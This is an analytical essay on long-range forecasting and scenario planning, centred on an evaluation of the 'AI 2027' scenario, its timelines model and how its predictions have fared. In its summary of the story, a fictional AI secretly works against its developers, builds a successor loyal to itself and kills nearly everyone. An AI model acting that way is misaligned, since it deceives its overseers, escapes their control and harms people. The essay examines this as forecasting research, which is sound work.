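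The record of AI forecasting supports the complaint about calibration. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. They add that forecasts can change what they predict, since optimistic ones attract money and talent to AI and pessimistic ones may drive them away. Moore's Law, for example, began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry worked to meet.

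These problems don't show that long-range forecasting fails everywhere. Tetlock has tested it on subjects that change more slowly than AI.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that Tetlock gathered in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to his main study of experts. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years, they estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. The researchers chose subjects where change is rare and its causes are fairly well known, so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance of predicting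 well.

The table shows the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts. Lower scores are better. Specialists were people who had studied the subject professionally, and the others were well-educated generalists.

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Give every case the true frequency of change (12% and 23%) | 0.10 | 0.17 |
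| Predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Both groups beat the rule based on the true frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear specialists did especially well, on average giving a 72 percent chance to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9 percent to the rest, while generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. Specialists on borders had no such advantage over generalists. One explanation Tetlock and colleagues find plausible is that the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-understood principles, while political science has no equally solid principles for predicting when a region will secede.

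The nuclear specialists were also well calibrated. Across the three time spans, their stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by only four or five percentage points. But the questions made good calibration easier, since some required little skill, such as judging that Sweden was unlikely to build a bomb. Sixty-five percent of all answers in the study were zero.

The specialists' success at spotting new nuclear powers is also based on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The study counts each country once for every year and time span in which the forecasters judged it, so these three account for ten positive outcomes, five of them from Pakistan. Pakistan's tests followed India's in 1998, so even the three cases weren't independent. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they biased the test by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

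### How far the result carries over to AI

The nuclear result is weak evidence about forecasts of transformative AI. In 1997 the nuclear specialists were judging which countries would acquire a technology that was already half a century old, whereas AI forecasters have to judge when somebody will invent a new one, with no earlier cases to learn from. A test explosion is also much easier to recognise than the arrival of human-level AI. The result may be better evidence about slow-moving parts of AI development, such as how many countries will be able to make the most advanced chips in 2050.

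Forecasters can at least check long-range probabilities for consistency without waiting for the outcome. If an event has a probability of *f* in one period, and the risk stays constant and independent from one period to the next, the chance that it happens within *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A 10 percent chance within five years thus implies 19 percent within ten years and 41 percent within 25. Most forecasters in the study who gave at least a 10 percent chance within five years gave lower figures for the longer periods than this formula does, though the nuclear specialists came closest to it. Someone who gives transformative AI a 10 percent chance by 2031 and only 15 percent by 2051 should be able to explain why the yearly chance of its arrival falls. Forecasts that pass this check can still be wrong.

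Forecasts of catastrophes are even harder to judge. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11 percent, and the generalists put it at 18 percent. None was used, so the specialists got the better score. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73, which is bad for both but worse for the specialists. Because history happens only once, we can't tell whether the specialists understood the danger better or were lucky. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have the same problem, because if none happens by 2050, everyone who called it unlikely will score well, however great the danger was.

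Defenders of scenarios without probabilities are therefore right that nobody can yet demonstrate calibration on transformative AI, but forecasters can demonstrate it on some other questions that look 25 years ahead.

### Two policies and three futures

An example with invented figures can help show whether a planner can do without probabilities. A ministry must choose between two policies on AI. Under policy A, it hires technical staff, builds laboratories for testing AI systems and prepares emergency measures now, which costs 10 billion euros however fast AI progresses. Under policy B, it waits, which costs nothing if progress is slow, 5 billion euros if it is moderate, and 60 billion if it is rapid, because the ministry then has to improvise in a crisis.

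One way to choose a policy without probabilities is to pick the one whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does there than the best available policy would have done.

| Scenario | Cost of A | Cost of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate progress | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Rapid progress | 10 | 60 | 0 | 50 |

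The largest regret is 10 with A and 50 with B, so the ministry picks A. If its scenario team had left out rapid progress as too far-fetched, B would be cheaper in both remaining scenarios and have no regret, so the ministry would pick B. The same thing happens with a simpler rule, such as rejecting any policy that costs more than 20 billion in any scenario. That rule excludes B only if the set includes rapid progress.

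The ministry could instead compare average costs. If *r* is the probability of rapid progress, and slow and moderate progress are equally likely, the expected cost of B in billions is

2.5 × (1 − *r*) + 60 × *r* = 2.5 + 57.5*r*

This is lower than 10 only if *r* is below 7.5 / 57.5, or about 13 percent. A ministry that leaves out the rapid scenario therefore makes the same choice as one that puts its probability below 13 percent, while including it leads to the same choice as a probability above that. The selection of scenarios affects the decision as a probability would, even if nobody states one.

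That matters if the officials' beliefs differ from the ones their choice implies. If they all privately think that rapid progress has a 1 percent chance, the expected cost of B is about 3 billion, and by including the scenario they spend 7 billion more than they expect to save. They may still have good reasons to do so, for example because a loss of 60 billion would ruin the country, but they should know how much they are paying for that insurance.

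Adding one scenario can also reverse the choice. Suppose somebody adds a scenario in which spies take over the new testing laboratories, so that A costs 80 billion and B costs 20 billion. A's largest regret rises to 60 billion, and the ministry switches to B. Most people would want to know how likely that scenario is before letting it decide the choice.

### Where to set the alarm

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers make a similar argument about precaution in general. They were answering Nassim Taleb, author of *The Black Swan*, and his co-authors, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade". Taleb's group thought skill in short-term tournaments was useless against rare disasters, and that society should take precautions against dangers that can multiply through a whole system.

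The tournament's organisers had deliberately picked questions about events whose probability seemed to lie between 10 and 90 percent. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can cope with much rarer events, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer.

But Taleb's group also accepts that some warnings are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues argue that people can't separate these from serious warnings without judging how likely the feared events are. If people refuse to make that judgment, anyone with a frightening enough story can veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

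A forecaster's skill is different from her caution. In one hypothetical example, a superforecaster who wants to catch 84 percent of real dangers will also raise the alarm in 50 percent of harmless cases, while an ordinary forecaster will do so in 67 percent. To catch 99 percent of real dangers, the superforecaster has to accept false alarms in 90 percent of harmless cases and the ordinary forecaster in 96 percent. How many false alarms to tolerate is a value judgment for policymakers, but more accurate forecasters can catch the same share of real dangers with fewer false alarms. A scenario team that gives no probabilities still raises false alarms and can't estimate how many.

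Guides to scenario planning sometimes recommend choosing scenarios that are about equally likely. To do that, a team has to estimate probabilities, which it then leaves out of the report.

Defenders can answer that they choose scenarios by how much damage each could do and how that damage would spread. Taleb's group similarly limits its precautions to dangers that can multiply. By that standard, planners have a better reason to include a leaked AI model that anyone can copy than a faulty one on a single company's servers. But somebody still has to judge whether the leak could happen and whether the damage would spread, and those are judgments of likelihood.

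Defenders have a stronger argument when they say that a rough judgment is often enough. The 13 percent threshold in the example depends on how likely slow progress is compared with moderate progress, but it always stays between 9 and 17 percent. An official who thinks the chance of rapid progress is about one in three can choose A without deciding whether she means 30 percent or 40. The lack of demonstrated calibration matters much less to her than to a colleague whose estimate of 12 percent falls within that range.

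Planners can also look for a policy that makes the exact probability less important. Suppose policy C hires a small technical staff now and drafts plans for expanding it quickly. It costs 3 billion if progress is slow, 6 billion if it is moderate and 15 billion if it is rapid. Its largest regret is 5 billion, the lowest of the three policies. It also has the lowest expected cost as long as the probability of rapid progress is between about 4 and 52 percent, with slow and moderate progress again equally likely. Officials who can't agree on an exact probability might well agree that it falls within that range.

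The best argument for planning with scenarios without probabilities is that people who compare several futures may invent a policy like C, which they would have missed if they had argued over whether A or B was right. But the ministry needs probabilities to find out how wide the range is. And if its team leaves out rapid progress, the team will choose B under the regret rule even when C is available.

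Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done differently in late 2019 if his advisers had raised their estimate of the probability of a pandemic from 1 percent to 10. For the ministry, the same increase in the probability of rapid progress would make C cheaper than B on average. A planner who only noted that rapid progress was "plausible" would miss the change.

### What experiments say about the benefits

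Scenarios might still be worth writing if they make people notice futures they had ignored. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments in the literature on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgment. All three used students, and the two that measured confidence got opposite results.

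Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested how scenarios affect the ranges people put around their estimates. His business students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, and gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. This was an improvement if their first ranges were too narrow, as overconfident people's are. But he had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges just because they were asked twice.

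Schoemaker thinks scenarios help by using one bias to offset another. People find detailed stories too believable, which is the weakness behind the conjunction fallacy, so a detailed story about a different future reduces their overconfidence in the one they expected. His defence accepts most of what critics say about the psychology of scenarios. But nothing ensures that the two errors are the same size. In Tetlock's Canadian exercise, the foxes clearly overcorrected, giving probabilities that added up to about 2 instead of 1.

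According to Phadnis and colleagues, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group. They asked psychology students to forecast 50 years ahead on subjects such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Students who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than students who read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that these results may differ from Schoemaker's because of the control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects. People asked about AI in 2050 are probably more like the psychology students, because they have no experience of the subject.

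In the remaining student experiment, by Meissner and Wulf (2013), scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same options are worded differently. The students also said that their decisions were better, but this finding is less useful because people who have put effort into an exercise may well praise its results.

Phadnis and colleagues tested people who make such decisions for a living. In workshops at American transport agencies, executives and government planners judged whether to build particular roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The team had written four scenarios with the two-axis method. Each expert first gave an opinion on every project, then read one scenario and spent the morning discussing it with others who had read the same one. In the afternoon the groups compared all the scenarios, and everyone gave their opinions again.

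Two of the workshops measured confidence, one at a state transport department and one at a port. At the transport department, 55 percent of 343 judgments changed between the start and the end, in the recommendation, the confidence or both. At the port, about 70 percent of 285 did. Yet overall confidence hardly moved, because some experts became surer while others became less sure. At the port it went from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. These workshops also had no control group, because the agencies needed the experts' real advice. Some of the changes might therefore have happened without any scenarios.

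After working with a single scenario, experts grew more favourable to projects that were useful in it and less favourable to the others. Phadnis and colleagues had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the one an expert received was no evidence about which future was coming. An expert may have learned something about a port by imagining it in a world with less trade. But if the scenario also persuaded her that trade would decline, her new opinion of the port depended partly on which scenario she happened to be assigned. Someone planning for advanced AI who reads only one detailed scenario runs the same risk.

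After seeing several scenarios, the experts also preferred more flexible ways of making particular investments. Of the four studies' findings, this comes closest to the planning benefit that defenders claim, since policy C in the ministry's example is this kind of flexible option. It doesn't show that the experts had noticed futures they used to neglect or that their choices will turn out better. Nobody may ever know whether the choices were better, because so much else affects a port over 30 years.

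### Shell in 1973

Defenders usually point to Shell, which was already using scenarios when oil prices jumped in 1973. Its successful response brought the method to other companies' attention. By 1981, according to a survey cited by Phadnis and colleagues, 38 percent of the thousand largest American companies reported using it.

Shell's success makes it plausible that scenarios can prepare managers for a shock, but it is one company's response to one crisis. To credit the scenarios, we would need to know what Shell's managers would have done without them. We would also need to know how many companies wrote scenarios and were no better prepared, and such failures rarely become famous. The encyclopedia article *Scenario planning* suggests that the approach may have had more impact outside Shell than within it.

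Comparing many companies would help with the selection problem but would not establish cause and effect. One field study found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. Phadnis and colleagues object that stronger companies may be more likely to use it.

### RAND's advice to governments

Despite this thin evidence, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan for AI as defence planners do, without first agreeing on probabilities. They want planners to use AGI forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools", so a forecast of rapid progress would help an agency work out what it might face. They also say that preparing for difficult scenarios often produces tools useful in easier ones.

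The advice is most convincing for measures that pay off in almost any future. Its examples include technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems, which would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. But strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it will arrive soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it won't. To make choices like these, a government has to ask how likely each case is. Sarma and colleagues recognize the danger of not asking, and warn that the fear of being unprepared, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of spending.

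The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did the primary drafting of the RAND report from the researchers' outlines, and the researchers then revised and checked the text. They found wrong and invented citations in the drafts, and each author afterwards checked every reference. Readers can judge the recommendation on its merits, but the summaries of other people's research need more caution because, as the researchers acknowledge, different models may share blind spots. The models also came from companies whose future the report discusses, although it recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of such companies.

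In their report, Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and progress in AI will continue, though perhaps at a different rate. They consider a long stagnation plausible but don't work out what it would mean. If a ministry followed them and dropped the slow-progress scenario, the largest regret of policy A would fall from 10 to 5, and early preparation would look safer than it did with all three scenarios.

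## AI 2027: a detailed scenario tested against events

*AI 2027* is one of the few scenarios with enough dates and figures for anyone to check within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published it in April 2025 with help from the blogger Scott Alexander. It came from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving the AI developer OpenAI. It describes, mostly month by month, how AI could develop from unreliable assistants in 2025 into systems far more capable than any human by the end of 2027. In the introduction, they call the story their best guess and give their goal as "predictive accuracy". That makes it a "most likely" scenario, which Kahn would have refused to call a scenario.

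### The story and its two endings

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its AI research. AI 2027 expresses the speed-up as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

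| Date in the story | What the best AI systems can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help with coding, under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Do all coding better, faster and more cheaply than humans | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with a few humans still adding ideas | 10 |
| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any human | 50 |
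| December 2027 (race ending) | Far outperform the best humans at every cognitive task | – |

In February 2027, China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's systems, which keeps China's leading developer close behind. In the autumn, researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down while China is only two months behind.

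In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4. AI systems run a fast-growing robot economy, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humans keep control of the American systems, though very few people may end up holding power.

### Writing it period by period

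Lifland said on Daniel Filan's podcast, in the episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), that he wrote the first draft in early 2024. The team wrote the story in order, from the period up to mid-2025 through to an ending. Then they scrapped it and started again. More than 100 people commented on drafts, and Alexander rewrote several to make them more engaging.

Always choosing the most likely event for the next month makes a scenario too calm. Suppose each month has a 3 percent chance of some extraordinary event. Any given month will probably pass without one, but the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. Lifland says the team tried to allow for this and probably should have included more strange events, although each one would have given critics something improbable to attack.

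The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 players that starts in the scenario's April 2027. The designers chose that date because they consider it the last point at which the story is anywhere close to a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence, but they get there in different ways. The AI follows human intentions in some games and not in others, some games include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. The scenario has only two endings, so readers see much less of this variety than the authors did.

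Five supporting forecasts accompany the scenario, on computing power, security, the goals of AI systems, "timelines" (when AI will automate coding) and "takeoff" (how fast it then reaches superintelligence). For computing power, the authors more or less ran their model first and then wrote the story to illustrate the results. For the AI systems' goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the most likely one. But Lifland told Filan that the timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, mostly to explain the authors' reasoning. The takeoff forecast did influence the spacing of the milestones. The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began, and moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much rewriting.

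The authors finished the race ending before they wrote the slowdown ending, which starts from the same situation and shows how humans might most plausibly stay in control. They say the slowdown ending isn't a recommendation. Lifland adds that a single ending might have made the team look more certain than it was. The authors also tried to write a safer ending, in which developers had much longer to make their systems trustworthy, but couldn't find a version of international politics that would allow it and that they believed. That failure reflects their view of how governments would behave and doesn't prove such a future impossible. In July 2026 the project published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is partly normative and shows the American government acting as the authors hope it would.

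### What the authors said about its likelihood

In their launch statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues described themselves as highly uncertain and hoped the story would broadly resemble reality. Lifland later explained that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They wrote what they thought most likely for the main points, such as the date and whether the AI would be misaligned, but knew that many of the details were improbable. Lifland remembers giving the particular goals of their misaligned AI a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

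In the race ending, a misaligned AI in control of the world kills everyone, an outcome the authors doubted. Lifland thinks such an AI would be less likely than not to do this, because keeping humans alive would take so few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put the probability close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario.

The title caused even more confusion, because most readers take "AI 2027" to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year and that their medians had been somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 47 percent over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she thinks there is a 72 percent chance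 that it will arrive after 2027.

The medians have since moved in both directions.

| Date of the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029, AGI in 2030 | Automated coder in 2032, AGI in 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder earlier by a similar amount |
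| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher around the end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would find harder to give up than all its human software engineers. This is a lower bar than the original scenario's "superhuman coder". A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The gap between two median dates can differ from the median time between the events, because medians of long-tailed distributions can't simply be added or subtracted. Lifland's medians for the automated coder and AGI are three years apart, but his median for the time between them is only 1.25 years.

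Some of the revisions were based on new measurements and others on impressions. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder must be able to handle from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If the task length that models can handle doubles every four months, this change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

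### Does the detail persuade beyond the evidence?

Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that a story with this many plausible causes will seem more likely than it is. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun that people usually write fiction to entertain or prove a point, whereas he and his colleagues tried to predict what would happen. Alexander's later rewrite changed how the story reads, but the events remained the team's best guess.

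This is a good answer to people who think the authors invented events for effect, but it doesn't answer the psychological objection. Rewriting a story to be more engaging adds no evidence, so readers who find the new version more believable are responding to the style. The authors wanted some of this effect. Lifland said they hoped for a wide audience, and that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convert the reader to its authors' beliefs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus more bluntly called it a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a *Guardian* article. On the project's website, the authors thank Marcus for reviewing the text.

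Nobody seems to have measured how reading AI 2027 changes people's forecasts. Researchers could easily test this by asking one group for the chance of superintelligence by 2030 after reading the story, and another after reading only the supporting forecasts. Lifland thinks many readers moved in the right direction, towards taking fast progress seriously, but he says some fixed on 2027 more than the team had anticipated.

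Neither Tetlock nor the superforecasters from his tournaments, as a group, appear to have published a detailed assessment of AI 2027. But people with good forecasting records did work on it. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and the company FutureSearch supplied independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue. Their skill is a reason to take its forecasts seriously, though such records come mostly from questions that resolve within a year or two.

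### The timelines model and its critics

The timelines model starts from the time horizon of AI systems. The research organisation METR measures this by giving a system tasks that take skilled people different amounts of time and finding the task length at which it succeeds 50 or 80 percent of the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. "AI 2027" said that if the trend kept accelerating, AI systems could by March 2027 be 80 percent reliable at software tasks that take people years. The model then adds time for the differences between METR's tasks and real work.

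How much the trend accelerates matters enormously. Suppose the horizon is 15 minutes today and an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 8,000 times as long, so it takes about 13 doublings. At four months each, they take 52 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, they take

4 × (1 − 0.9¹³) / 0.1 ≈ 30 months

The forecast moves by almost two years because of an assumption that a few years of data can barely test. On the accelerating curve, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite on a definite date.

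The pseudonymous writer titotal published the best-known critique of this model. Lifland told Filan that titotal had made some good points and the team had changed the model in response. He disagreed with other technical points and with nearly all of titotal's arguments that such exercises have little value. Peter Johnson had pointed out problems earlier. In July 2025 the authors reported that updates had pushed the model's median back by a year and a half. That December they replaced a graph on the main page because they had generated its curve incorrectly.

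These corrections damage the scenario less than one might expect, because its date didn't come from the model. For the same reason, the model never supported the date as strongly as its place on the website suggested. Readers who found 2027 convincing because a quantitative model seemed to imply it should have become less confident when the model changed, and again when they learned how the authors had chosen the year.

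One such assumption can make a forecast badly wrong. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on an earlier model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She predicted spending on AI and the price of computing power quite well, but assumed algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year when the actual figure was about 200 percent.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Besides the dispute about acceleration, nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The team therefore added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their engineers. All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But each method sets only the level at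 which coding becomes automated, and the rest of the model is the same, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate models.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind scenarios like this one. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects on the economy and society to take decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even after a technology works. Malcolm Murray, a risk specialist quoted by Antena 3, similarly says that real-world inertia will delay complete social change.

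The first part of AI 2027 largely avoids this objection, since the decisive changes take place inside one company. OpenBrain's staff already build AI systems and want to use them in their own work, so the company doesn't need to persuade hospitals or courts to use AI. AI 2027 also includes bottlenecks within the company. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, but its algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still need scarce computing power. A critic would have to argue that this bottleneck or another is much tighter than the scenario assumes.

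The objection is much stronger against the events of 2028, when robots build factories that build more robots. In the story, the United States and China set up special zones where this economy can grow almost unrestricted, because each fears falling behind. If the usual permits, safety rules and local objections still applied, the robots would spread far more slowly, even if research had advanced exactly as the scenario describes. The AI Futures Project replied to the essay in a July 2025 post, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

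### Grading the first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

A pace of 100 percent means that events keep up with the scenario, and a pace of 50 percent means that they take twice as long. In the scenario, the leading companies reach a valuation of 500 billion dollars in June 2025, two months after its publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, which is a pace of about a third. Its revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about 20 billion dollars a year instead of 18 billion.

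If events move at a fraction of the scenario's pace, the time they take is their time in the scenario divided by that fraction. The takeoff in AI 2027 runs from January to December 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 to 49 months after publication.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
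| 90% | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The authors get the same dates for 65 percent, but then move them to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly than before.

The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. The authors made 15 quantitative predictions, seven of them about computing power. They averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 or 66 percent, depending on the kind of average. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They chose the lower figures, even though these made their scenario look worse, because they reasonably consider computing power less informative than capabilities.

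The result for time horizons depends on the version of the prediction. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace predicted by the mistaken curve on the original website. It was at 104 percent of the pace predicted by a typical curve from the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027.

The lowest figure, 17 percent, concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the overall grade rests mostly on measures remote from what AI can do in the real world. One of the authors replied there that the figure was 17 percent mainly because they had changed their estimate of the starting level. After AI 2027 came out, METR published an experiment in which programmers took longer with AI tools from early 2025 than without them. The AI Futures Project told readers that the original estimate for early 2025 had therefore been too high.

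An invented example shows how this produces such a low figure. Suppose the scenario predicts that AI's speed-up of research will rise from 20 to 50 percent over a year, but it actually rises from 5 to 25 percent. The actual increase is 20 points, two thirds of the predicted 30. But measured against the scenario's curve, the speed-up ends the year only 5 points above the predicted starting level, which is 17 percent of the predicted increase.

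Authors who grade themselves may be too generous, especially when their predictions are in words rather than numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their figures in a spreadsheet for others to check. They admit some clear misses, such as imagining the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, when they put the real lead among American companies at 0 to 2 months. Other predictions were harder to grade. They had predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots behaved outrageously without encouragement from users. In 2025 a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", but they left open whether to count it because users had partly prompted it. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found the world about a month behind the scenario in September 2025, but noted that the predictions for mid-2025 were the easiest to verify.

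The authors later raised their estimate of the pace. A July 2026 note put it closer to 75 percent, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

### Why an accurate 2025 says little about 2027

The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends. From 2027 on, the story depends on AI systems speeding up the research that improves them, which had hardly begun when the authors wrote it. They say their uncertainty grows substantially at that point, and that the rise from research engineer to superintelligence could be up to five times faster or slower than in the story, taking anywhere from a little over two months to about five years instead of one year.

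People who disagree about AI in 2027 could also have agreed about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect human-level AI to arrive late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks (the standard tests for AI systems) or because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things. Rapid progress on benchmarks won't change the mind of someone who holds the second view.

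Suppose someone gives a takeoff in 2027 a probability of 20 percent. She thinks the milestones for 2025 had an 80 percent chance of arriving on time if the takeoff was coming, and a 60 percent chance if it wasn't. Once they arrive, her probability should rise to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 25 percent

Suppose she learns instead that AI has already made AI research much faster. This would be a far better indicator. If she had thought such a speedup 60 percent likely with a takeoff coming and 10 percent likely without one, her probability of a takeoff should rise from 20 to 60 percent.

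METR published an estimate of this kind in the autumn of 2026, concluding that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of AI 2027. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress much.

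This is the strongest evidence so far for the later part of the scenario, but "five months ahead" describes one company on one measure, while the estimate of 70 to 90 percent covered many measures. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at the lower end much less of the acceleration would be left to explain. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thought the change in forecasts was in the right direction, but worried that some people had started treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

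Grades like these also leave out the part of the story that worries the authors most, which is that the AI secretly opposes its developers. Another reader of the LessWrong version observed that people can score coding benchmarks but can't yet score the claim that a model is aligned. The story could be right about every capability in 2027 and wrong about this opposition. If it were right about both, the developers might not discover the opposition in time to grade that prediction.

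### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

Kokotajlo had tried something similar in August 2021 with *What 2026 Looks Like*, which covers 2022 to 2026. The AI 2027 website says the 2021 scenario got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. More than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo predicted that models would reason in written steps, that developers would use more computing power to run them, that single training runs would cost $100 million, and that governments would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the AI 2027 website before its launch, called the earlier scenario remarkably accurate given the difficulty of the task.

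The prediction of chip controls is particularly impressive, because extrapolating trends would not have produced it. But the praise comes mostly from Kokotajlo's colleagues and people who share many of his views, and they list his successes without comparing them with what other informed people expected in 2021. There is also a selection problem, as with Shell in 1973, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and the ones whose predictions failed aren't known for them.

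Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario stopped before any takeoff, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the new scenario as the sequel he had promised. His success with the 2021 scenario gives readers a reason to trust his account of 2025 and 2026, but much less reason to trust his account of 2027 and after, for which neither he nor anyone else has a comparable record.

### Can a scenario change what it describes?

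AI 2027 reached people who make decisions about AI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview when discussing the AI race with China. Congressional staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have played the tabletop exercise. The AI Futures Project also testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. None of this shows that a government or company acted differently because of the scenario, and its influence would be hard to separate from that of the visible, rapid progress in AI.

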